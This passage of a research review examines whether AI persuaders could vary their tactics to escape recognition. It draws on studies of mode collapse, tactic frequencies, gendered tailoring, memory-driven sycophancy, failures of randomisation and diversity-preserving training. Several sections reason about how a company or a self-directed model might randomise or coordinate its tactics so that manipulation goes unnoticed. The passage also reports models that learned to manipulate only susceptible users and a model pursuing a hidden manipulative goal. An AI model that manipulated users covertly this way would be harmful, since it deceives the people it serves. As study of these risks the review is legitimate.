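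That is still a lot of repetition. Counting every comparison, the newer models had an effective number of 6.2 metaphors, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that listed several. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. Time was the least varied of the twelve topics by the original study's measure of how similar a model's answers are.

The more serious problem is that a similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar two answers would be if the models were not repeating themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* gives a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, though it warns that this isn't a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts share no topic, so nearly any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that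 expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

Not all of the effect disappears. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that neither study knows how varied people would be. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that keep using it may be imitating people faithfully. They tried to collect human answers for three prompts through crowdsourcing, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. (They also found that rewording the prompt increased measured diversity.)

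### Comparisons with people

Davey and colleagues took human answers from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt, and had 23 models answer each prompt 50 times. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. This is somewhat unfair because it compares one model with several people, but answers from different models were also more alike, at 0.750, than answers from different people. Basque was the only language in which people were more alike than models.

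The models also wrote about four times as much as the people, which could affect similarity. To check this, the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared runs of four characters, a measure that ignores meaning. The gap on that measure barely changed. However, the human baseline has only three answers per prompt, and the study covers only models with public weights.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, counted identical answers instead of using similarity scores. He asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and in one further prompt to pick any English word. Each model answered each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools, and "serendipity" 46% for any English word. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

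For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers people gave in earlier psychology experiments. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's. For 14 categories he also counted one vote per model, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a more varied sample would probably have made the difference larger.

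Models that avoid the most common answer often share a second choice. When asked for a condiment, models that didn't name ketchup named mustard 91% of the time. If persuasion tactics follow the same pattern, a persuader that drops its best-known tactic may switch to the same replacement as its competitors. A model with an unusual preference may still repeat it. Most models name cheddar when asked for a cheese, but Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs. A persuader that favored a rare tactic as consistently would differ from its competitors, but its users would still encounter that tactic repeatedly.

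The findings on metaphors and cheeses may not apply to persuasion, because a model could vary more in how it persuades than in how it answers trivia. The nearest evidence in Parikh's review of earlier work is a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, which found that six models shared one template for expressing empathy. Similarity scores can't settle the question, because even metaphors as different as a river and a thief score 0.7. Researchers would have to label and count the tactics in real persuasive conversations.

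### Where in training the variety goes

Parikh's measurements suggest that models lose most of their variety before reward training, which makes the formula for reward training a weaker explanation of these results. Post-training typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Next comes preference optimization, which moves the model toward replies that raters preferred, and then reinforcement learning. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so Parikh gave the same 96 prompts to those copies.

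For the largest of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across all 105 models changed as follows:

| Stage | Share matching the common answer |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After preference optimization | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Most of the change came before the model received any reward. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest change in the two smaller models whose training stages were published. In one of them, the later stages moved the model slightly away from the common answers.

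Part of that first step is learning to answer questions, since before post-training a model may respond to "Name a tree" by continuing the text in some other way. Parikh also examined the probabilities the models gave to the most likely answers. Before post-training, the common answer already ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that figure in the largest model. Fine-tuning instead made the model give the answer it already favored more consistently.

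Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. Parikh notes that Liu, using a different measure, traced the loss of variety within a model to preference optimization. If Parikh is right, the reward formula explains less of the repetition in current models than it seems to. But it still explains why later training wouldn't restore the variety. The formula's starting model is then the fine-tuned one, and answers that earn equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in that model.

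Developers' choices also affect how much a model repeats itself. The DeepSeek releases v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but the first gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the second in only seven. A developer might therefore be able to train a more varied persuader, though much of v3.2's variety came from sampling unlikely answers more often rather than from different first choices.

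More capable models are not reliably more varied. In four of the six major model families that Parikh followed, newer releases gave more conventional answers, while some recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Reasoning doesn't seem to add variety either, since 22 of the 25 models whose reasoning he could switch off gave more conventional answers with it on. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model handled a language, the less varied its answers were compared with people's.

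### Predictable for each person, varied across people

The formula for the ideal trained model gives a separate set of probabilities for each prompt x. A collapsed model is predictable once the prompt is fixed, but it can respond to different prompts in very different ways. Zhang and colleagues describe this as different prompts collapsing to different modes, where a mode is the most likely answer. Parikh found the same pattern when he asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, whereas apple dominates when the prompt just asks for a fruit.

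If different people reward different tactics, a model can be predictable in each conversation but varied across the population. In the earlier example, three equal groups each have their own best tactic (0.30 against 0.10 for the others). With β at 0.02 and equal starting odds, the ideal model is about 22,000 times as likely to use a person's best tactic as either alternative. Its effective number of tactics is almost exactly 1 for each person and 3 across the population. Mode collapse would even help a persuader that personalizes, because the model would hardly ever pick the wrong tactic for someone.

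Mode collapse is a much bigger problem for a persuader that relies on randomization than for one that relies on personalization, because randomization requires the model to use several tactics in response to the same prompt. With β at 0.02, even a small difference in reward prevents that. Two tactics that start out equally likely will stay within a 60–40 split only if their rewards differ by no more than about 0.008.

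A model that knows something about a person will learn to choose its tactics to match only if rewards differ from person to person during training. Williams and colleagues' models learned to single out susceptible users because only those users rewarded the harmful replies. A model trained instead on the average judgment of many raters may learn one tactic that suits the average person and change only the details for each customer.

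People also have to differ enough in what persuades them. If 90% of them respond best to one tactic and 10% to another, a model that chooses perfectly for each person has an effective number of tactics of only 1.4 across the population, and nearly everyone encounters the same one.

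## Which tactics models use, and how much they change with the person

Models that nearly always compare time to a river might still persuade people in many different ways. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) labels and counts the tactics in a large number of everyday conversations in which the user just wants information or advice. In its opening example, a student whose depression makes it hard to finish assignments asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot answers that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, and that demand for campus counseling has risen by 40%. Along with some help, this answer includes two persuasion tactics, social proof and an appeal to statistics.

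### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

The researchers turned each of 40 popular Reddit posts into a one-sentence question. The posts came from four forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated things. A language model played the user in one of 15 response styles, such as arguing, venting or telling anecdotes, and one of five models answered: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3. Each combination of question, style and model ran once with an instruction to be persuasive and once without, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

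Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled every reply, including its own, with up to three tactics from a list of 40. Although the models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one tactic. Logical appeal (arguing by step-by-step reasoning) appeared in 68.9% of replies, and framing (presenting something in a light that favors one conclusion) in 34.3%. Reflective thinking (asking questions that lead users to reason their own way to a conclusion), encouragement, and evidence-based persuasion were the next most common. Of the 40 tactics, 35 appeared at least once.

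For comparison, Poungpeth and colleagues labeled 372 of the most upvoted comments that people had written under the same posts. Only 22.6% of the comments used logical appeal, and people relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The 22.6% figure overstates the difference between people and models, because more than a third of the comments contained no tactic. Among comments with a tactic, about 36% used logical appeal, still only about half the models' rate.

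The comments contained 27 different tactics, and the model replies contained 35. This doesn't show that the models have a wider repertoire than people, because there were twenty times as many model replies, which gave rare tactics many more chances to appear.

### A favorite with a long tail

These results can support either side of the argument, because one tactic appears in more than two thirds of replies but nearly every tactic on the list appears in at least one. The effective number of tactics would help settle whether this range is narrow or wide, but the labels allow only a rough estimate. A reply can have three labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100, and converting them to shares requires knowing how many labels a typical reply has. The reported rates would imply an effective number of about 5 if replies averaged fewer than two labels and the rarer tactics hardly appeared,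 or about 21 if every reply had three labels and the rarer tactics split the remainder evenly. Both estimates pool five models and four topics, and a single model on a single topic would usually vary its tactics less.

The data on rarely used tactics is also the least reliable. When the researchers checked the labeling model against two human experts on 53 replies, only 58.3% of its labels matched one that either expert had given. The experts themselves agreed less on the rarer tactics than on the common ones. With thousands of replies, a few labeling mistakes are enough to add a tactic to the list. All five of the most common tactics also appear in the three worked examples in the labeling model's instructions, which may have made the model more likely to apply those labels.

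Someone talking to one of these models would see logical appeal in about seven of every ten replies, however many other tactics came with it. For that person, the number of rare tactics a model uses matters less than which tactics it uses most. The rare tactics are rare enough to go unrecognized, but they help a persuader avoid recognition only if it uses them instead of its most common tactic.

Logical appeal may not need to vary from person to person to avoid recognition. One example of it given to the labeling model explains how nicotine patches reduce cravings. A smoker who had asked how to quit would probably see that as just an answer, so the tactic can be common and still go unnoticed. Facts and evidence were also what persuaded people in several experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, so dropping them could make a model less persuasive.

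### When models have instructions to persuade

In the other half of the simulated conversations, the models had instructions to convince the user that their answer was correct. Logical appeal and framing, the tactics they already used most, rose to 77.4% and about 53%. Reflective thinking, which invites users to think for themselves, fell from about 21% to 3.7%.

The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. They described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and called for clarity and coherence, which is close to requesting a logical appeal. But *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) also found that models tend to use rational persuasion by default. When prompted for emotional persuasion, some models in that study adapted, while others used similar principles of social influence regardless of the prompt.

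Manipulative tactics show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy with people while pursuing a hidden goal, and the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, such as false promises and a false sense of urgency. At least one cue appeared in 8.8% of the model's replies when it wasn't instructed to use them, and in 30.3% when it was. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and maligning some group as outsiders were the most common cues in every condition. However, all of these conversations were about politics, where it is easy to appeal to fear and blame, so the most common cues might differ on other subjects.

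### Conversations with real people

A model may not use the same tactics on a simulated user as on a real one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, labeled 3,563 conversations in which a real person received advice. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The adviser was another participant in 614 conversations and GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in the rest.

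| Tactic | Conversations with an AI adviser | Conversations with a human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the other person's view before correcting it | 57.2% | 25.1% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Flattery | 32.7% | 3.4% |
| Appeal to a scientific or logical principle | 31.0% | 8.1% |
| Analogy | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Asking about the person's own life | 9.5% | 0.8% |
| Appeal to authority | 6.5% | 5.9% |

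No tactic on this list dominates as much as logical appeal did in the simulated conversations, partly because the list divides reasoning into several kinds. The models used most of these tactics far more often than people did, but their messages were also about four times as long, which left room for more tactics. Jones and colleagues built the list from conversations with models, so it may miss tactics that people prefer.

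The tactics a model uses most can change quickly when its developer releases a new version. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. Someone who had learned to distrust GPT-4.5's compliments would have found far fewer in GPT-5. Replacing a model could therefore vary a persuader's tactics somewhat over time, though everyone who used the new model would still encounter the tactics it uses most. The comparison is a little uncertain, because the researchers had checked the labels against human judgment only in an experiment that did not include GPT-5. Changes between versions are also a reason not to rely on the exact percentages in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, since newer models have replaced the five it tested.

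### The topic matters more than the user's style

In the simulated conversations, logical appeal appeared in 76% to 82% of replies about politics, marketing and general explanations. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. If each topic supplied the same number of replies, logical appeal appeared in only about 40% of the mental health replies. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people, where mathematical reasoning and other content-based tactics varied a great deal from question to question, but flattery and other social tactics hardly did.

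This kind of variety does little for a persuader with one product or candidate, because it discusses the same subject with everyone. A person who talks to the same chatbot about many subjects will see a wider range of tactics, but so will every other user who asks similar questions.

The simulated user's response style mattered much less. Logical appeal remained dominant in all 15 styles. Models made some adjustments, such as giving more compliments to users who told anecdotes (up 16.4 percentage points) and more evidence to users who asked factual questions (up 11.8). But the styles are a weak test of personalization, because each one only briefly described how the user talks and gave the model no age, job, worries or beliefs to work with.

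In the experiments with real people, participants' existing beliefs did affect the model's tactics. When participants disagreed with the answer the model had to defend, it used more mathematics, appealed to authority more and acknowledged their view more. When they agreed, it flattered them more and asked more about their lives. But this divides people into only two groups on any question, and the model tends to treat everyone in a group similarly.

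### Tailoring to a group

A model can personalize by tailoring to a group, which means treating everyone who shares some attribute alike, or by tailoring to an individual, which means using what that person has said or done. Tailoring to a group keeps a tactic rare only if the group is small.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write differently for men and women. The study used 300 requests, half for personal messages and half for political arguments. Each came in two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender, such as a message to "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". Thirteen models answered, and GPT-4o compared each pair of answers, scoring 19 categories of persuasive language from −3 to 3. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the text it read first.

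Every model's texts differed by the recipient's gender, in largely the same ways. Texts for women were warmer, more polite and more emotional, with more about relationships. Texts for men were more direct and practical, with more logic and more about achievement. When the task was to persuade a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3's text for the brother described it as something that could be a "game-changer" for their careers, while the text for the sister described it as a chance to spend quality time together. Human annotators who compared Llama's texts noticed the same general pattern. It also appeared in GPT-5-mini's texts in all 16 languages tested, and the gender differences were larger in GPT-5's personal messages than in GPT-4.1's.

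The study is better evidence for the direction of these differences than for their size. Its instructions described the models as skilled at persuading different target groups, which invites them to tailor their texts. The instructions also told GPT-4o to call one text slightly stronger in a category if it saw any minor difference. A model could get these results by using the same tactics on everyone and changing only the emphasis.

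Even large differences of this kind would do little to help a persuader avoid recognition. If a model used warmth on all women and directness on all men, each tactic would still reach about half of all people. Some of the tailoring is also obvious. One of Llama's arguments against a carbon tax begins, "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting". Gendered terms appeared in 98% of its arguments for a female audience.

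Its personal messages to women contained such terms only 11% of the time, which makes the tailoring harder to see. A woman who receives a warm message would have to read the version for a man to discover that the warmth depends on her gender. People could find the pattern by comparing their messages, even messages from different chatbots, because all 13 models lean the same way. Tailoring to a group can therefore become a tactic that people recognize.

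Tailoring messages to a second attribute of the audience may not add new tactics. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), three models wrote messages about climate change for different audiences. Messages for men and for younger people tended to be more assertive, and those for women and for older people were warmer, so age and gender changed the messages in much the same way. These differences grew when the prompts contained more context, so more information about an audience can lead a model to rely more on a stereotype.

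Even a fuller profile doesn't guarantee much variety. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested models with 50 profiles based on real participants, listing gender, age, occupation, race or ethnicity, and education. The models then played games in which they had to either match other players' answers or differ from them. The profiles made the models behave more like people, but the models were still significantly worse than people at giving different answers. The games didn't involve persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence about tactics.

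### Tailoring to an individual

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests how well models persuade clients with individual personas. In one successful conversation, the client mentions being a "lab tech". The model infers a scientific mindset from this and helps the client separate metaphor from reality. In another, the client complains that a protest blocks traffic and bothers friends, and the model switches from abstract principles to explaining what protests achieve in practice. Overly general replies often did worse.

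These are selected examples, but they show how a message can be tailored to a person without changing tactic. Both replies would probably count as logical appeals under the labels in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of real users, describes a similar pattern. Logical appeal was among the most common of the ten strategies in the models' replies, and in one case the model built its reply around examples the participant had given earlier.

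Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, also has to fit what each user believes, but the tactic itself is very common. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people talked aloud with GPT-4o about a contested political topic, and sycophancy was nearly universal. It affected how people experienced the conversation but not how much their opinions changed.

Memory seems to make models more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using artificial conversations in which a user had revealed a misconception. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that could reread the earlier conversation. Much of the increase came from the step in which the system extracts what to remember. This suggests that the summary keeps the user's mistaken belief but loses some of its context, such as the assistant's replies.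 One remedy the paper proposes is to store those replies too.

*PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy more broadly, to include cases where a user's stored identity or opinions bias an answer that should be neutral. For example, a model that knows a user's politics might give a more agreeable answer about the effects of rent control. The effect may vary by setting. According to *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), information about the user makes a model more emotionally aligned with that user, but its effect on the model's independence of judgment depends on the model's role.

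If memory affects persuasion in the same way, a model that remembers its users can tell each of them something different while flattering or agreeing with nearly all of them. But a persuader has to disagree with people at some point, and these memory tests measured how far models give in to users, not which tactics they use to change users' minds.

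## Whether a model can vary its tactics when asked or rewarded for it

What a model does by default is a poor guide to what it can do. A model that answers "oak" almost every time someone asks for a tree can still list dozens of trees. The models in *Spontaneous Persuasion* relied heavily on logical appeal but also used most of the other tactics on the list. A company that wanted more variety could ask the model for it, pick the tactic at random, or reward variety during training. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on poems, games and mathematics.

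### Asking for variety

Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-examined the metaphors about time, also tested whether different instructions would produce more varied metaphors. They asked 15 models for a metaphor on each of 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings that asked for originality, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In one rewording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

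The poet instruction sharply increased the variety of answers, as measured with embeddings. One measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a set of answers spreads in. It rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for all 15 models' answers together, and from 17.4 to 28.9 for the average model's own answers. The poet answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so longer text doesn't explain the increase.

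An embedding reflects wording as well as meaning. The researchers therefore also had a language model label the core idea in a sample of answers to the plain request and to the two rewordings described above. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% with the plain request to 34% or 35% with the rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet instruction and to 3.97 with the other, but neither increase was statistically significant.

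The true increase may have been larger, because the labeling counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 sampled answers shared it. The share of answers that fit no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas hardly changed if those answers were all variations on the counted ideas, but it rose from about 8 to between 19 and 24 if each was a new idea. The experiment can't show which is closer to the truth.

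A model could produce more ideas without using more tactics. If the charity from the earlier example asked a model for a more original appeal, the model might write that the whole street is singing and only one voice is missing. This message's embedding would be very different, and a labeler might count the image as a new idea, but the message would still use social proof.

The rewordings also did little to make the models differ from each other. The average answers of the 15 models stayed about as close together as before by one measure and spread out modestly by two others. If the same is true of persuasion, people who learn to spot one chatbot's "original" appeals will have some practice at spotting another's.

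Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, reported larger gains from Verbalized Sampling, in which the model gives several answers, with a probability for each, instead of one. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a varied set because that is the most typical response to such a request. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary requests, as measured by embeddings. After preference optimization, one open model kept 23.8% of its original diversity with ordinary requests and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

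Some of this variety clearly goes beyond wording. When asked to continue a story from "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three versions in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling it wrote about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables. People who compared pairs of texts also rated them as less alike, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

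| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the simpler request and 87.2% with a version of Verbalized Sampling, though a small Llama model did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling.

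Zhang and colleagues tested the method on persuasion in simulated conversations where one participant asks another to donate to Save the Children, but they used it to vary the person being persuaded. The simulated donors became more like real people in how they resisted and changed their minds, and the amounts they gave were closer to real donations. The persuader was a GPT-4.1 model with ordinary instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would give a persuader a wider range of tactics.

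Other researchers are less optimistic about instructions. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which studied book reviews and computer code, found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* says that existing methods soon repeat themselves, or offer the same type of creativity to every user with a similar question. The second problem would be worse for a persuader, because unusual appeals soon become common if a model offers the same ones to every customer.

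### Leaving the choice to chance

A model that can list twenty tactics still has to pick one for each message, and language models are bad at picking at random. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a model asked to play rock-paper-scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by asking a model to make several kinds of random pick, 200 times each. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases. From 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of cases, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. Models from five other families also favored particular answers of their own.

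In game theory, a "mixed strategy" means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent studies past rounds should play each move a third of the time, with no pattern. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models worked out the right mixed strategy for a similar game but failed to carry it out.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) also used matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two actions, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Without help, models played the same action nearly every time. They usually chose the more likely action even when the instructions gave exact probabilities to follow, and reasoning didn't solve the problem. Models that could see their past choices tended to alternate, fill quotas or stick with one action, all of which an opponent can learn. An opponent could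 get a better result after observing relatively few of a model's choices.

Every model followed the given probabilities closely when it had access to an outside source of random numbers. But in the game, some models stopped using that source when their own prize for one action went up. This is a mistake because a player's equilibrium mix in this game depends on the opponent's prizes. Human players also respond to their own prizes in this way. A persuader with the same habit would stop randomizing when one tactic was working especially well, giving its audience the most practice at recognizing that tactic.

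A model can also produce its own randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had models write a string of random characters and derive their choice from it. Without this step, GPT-4o's choices were badly skewed. When it was supposed to choose tails 70% of the time, its scores matched those of a model that chooses tails every time. The method reduced GPT-4o's average error by 92%, though the error was still about five times that of an ordinary random number generator. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the generator on the same task.

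They also tested the method against ten rock-paper-scissors programs designed to exploit patterns. Each program could see every earlier move by both players, while the model could see none. The model lost consistently when it chose freely, and it still had exploitable habits when told to choose randomly. With the method, its average score was close to zero, the expected score of a perfectly random player. People are probably much slower than these programs to notice a pattern, so a persuader might not need perfect randomness to avoid recognition.

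The random string also helped with open-ended requests. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.7 distinct answers in every eight when told to be diverse, and 6.2 with the random string. For product recommendations, the number rose from 4.1 to 5.9, but paraphrasing the question worked equally well. Recommending a different product changes the content but doesn't necessarily change the sales tactic. Misaki and Akiba also note that smaller models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, may fail to follow the steps correctly.

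### Copies that share no memory

A company that uses a model to talk to a million customers runs many copies of it at once, and a copy in one conversation normally has no access to the others. Suppose the company wants the copies to use twenty tactics equally often. A single salesperson could keep a tally and choose the least-used tactic, but the copies have no shared tally. If they all follow the same fixed rule with similar customers, they will all choose the same tactic.

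Remembering its own conversation doesn't stop a copy of the model from following the same pattern as every other copy. If they all open with flattery and switch to social proof in the next message, each customer sees both tactics. But every conversation still starts with flattery, so any customer can warn a friend to expect it.

If the copies choose independently at random, they can spread the tactics evenly without communicating. With twenty equally likely tactics, each would appear in about 50 of every 1,000 conversations, usually between 36 and 64. But this works only if each copy gives every tactic an equal chance. If every copy picks the same tactic 78% of the time, that tactic will appear in about 78% of all conversations, however many copies there are.

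The alternative is a coordinator outside the model, such as a program that draws a random number or keeps the tally and assigns each copy a tactic. Such a program is easy to write, so the models' poor randomizing would hardly stop a company that wanted to randomize. The proportions don't have to be exact, since an even split did almost as well as the best mix in the earlier payoff model when recognition carried a large penalty.

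The copies would still have to use the tactics they were assigned, and not every model in *Mind What You Ask For* changed its approach when prompted to. A coordinator's records might therefore show twenty tactics used equally often when customers were seeing far fewer.

Poor randomizing matters more for a model that tries to persuade people on its own initiative, because no company software chooses its tactics. Such a model would have to decide that varying its tactics was worthwhile and then find a source of randomness. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) treats these as separate abilities and tests only the decision, because it supplies the random options. The matching pennies results suggest that even a model with a random number generator may not use it when it should.

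### Rewarding results

In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that reward alone can teach a model to treat people differently. Their models learned from simulated user feedback, like a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings, to manipulate only the users who responded well to it.

This is weaker evidence about whether a model can vary its tactics, since learning when to manipulate someone is different from learning many ways to do it. Real users might also recognize a tactic after several conversations, which would change what the model learned.

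By 2026, many models no longer needed special training to exploit people selectively. In the customer-service tests described earlier, an added instruction was enough. Other researchers have since studied more closely what reward training does when several strategies succeed.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They built a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph or writing a piece of code, and their program also identified which solution the model had found. They trained a small model with three common methods on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, its correct solutions became less varied. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more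 than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number fell to as low as 22.

The seven leading models tested were also highly repetitive. All had an effective number of solutions below 1.5, on problems with up to 355 solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right on a set of 128 graph-coloring problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even hundreds of attempts missed many of the known solutions.

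Like Sinha and colleagues, they attribute the loss to training on the model's own attempts, which lets some solutions' small early lead over others grow. Eventually the model hardly ever produces the rare solutions, so training has almost no examples of them to reinforce. If this also happens with persuasion, an effective tactic could disappear because the model seldom tried it early in training.

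They found that different models tended to reach different solutions, so combining answers from two models covered more solutions. A company could likewise get some variety by using models from several developers. That may work less well for persuasion, because models from different developers often give similar answers to open-ended requests.

### Training methods that preserve variety

The loss can be avoided. d'Aliberti and colleagues developed a method called Re:Max that stores one example of each correct solution when the model first finds it. The model then practices all the stored solutions equally often, however rare they are in its new attempts. This raised both the success rate and the variety of solutions in three models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. With this method, a developer would not have to give up accuracy to get variety, at least on problems like these.

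Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that a model that loses strategies during training can eventually perform worse. They define a strategy as a group of solution attempts that training strengthens or weakens together, and found that these groups roughly match methods a person would recognize. Under five common training methods, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. They think accuracy dropped because the model had concentrated on too few strategies to solve varied problems.

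Huang and colleagues' analysis shows, as does the formula for the ideal trained model, that a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model can't keep it from settling on the best strategy when that strategy's reward is far enough ahead. They instead expose the model to several solution methods for each problem and balance how quickly it learns them. This improved scores on mathematics, science and coding tests by up to 13.4 percentage points over other training methods.

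A persuader with a varied audience might suffer from the same kind of collapse. If statistics work on some people and flattery on others, a model that loses the ability to use one of them will fail with part of its audience, even if nobody recognizes what it is doing. A developer who only wanted more sales would then have a reason to preserve several tactics, which might also make the persuasion somewhat harder to recognize.

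Another approach is to change what the training aims for. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that common methods concentrate on the first good solution they find. Their method takes a group of the model's attempts at a problem and sets a target probability for each one:

target for attempt i = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, the sum covers all attempts in the group, and α controls how evenly the target spreads the probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward these targets. On a set of hard optimization problems, the method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for a standard method.

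Attempts with equal rewards get equal targets, even if the model was previously more likely to make one of them. This removes one source of repetition, but the formula can still strongly favor one tactic. If a group contains one attempt with each of the earlier persuader's three tactics and α is 0.02, the best tactic gets nearly all the probability, as it did in ordinary reward training with β at 0.02. The targets cover only attempts the model has made, so a tactic it has never used gets no probability.

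Some developers may prefer to control variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit markers for different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also lets the user steer the model toward different kinds of answers, and reports that this preserved variety during later reward training on mathematics and code. If the modes matched persuasion tactics, a coordinator could choose among them at random, so the model would not need to be good at randomizing.

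None of these training methods rewards a tactic for being rare, which a persuader would need if recognition were its main problem. They also depend on knowing when two successful answers are really different. A program can check with certainty whether two graph colorings differ, but no such check exists for persuasion, and the model's labels in *Spontaneous Persuasion* often differed from those of human experts. A persuader rewarded for variety using such labels might learn to produce messages that are mislabeled as new tactics.

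## What varying tactics gains and costs the persuader

A company that sells through a chatbot has reason to vary its tactics only if the alternatives work nearly as well as its best one, or work better on some customers. Most of the evidence on this comes from political experiments, in which researchers measure how much a model's arguments for a policy or cause change people's views.

### How far ahead the best tactic is

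In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared tactics across three experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

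Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one, just to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.34 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report how much each of the others added or took away:

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Change from the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 |
| Free choice | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 |
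| Debate | Combine rhetorical elements found in parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
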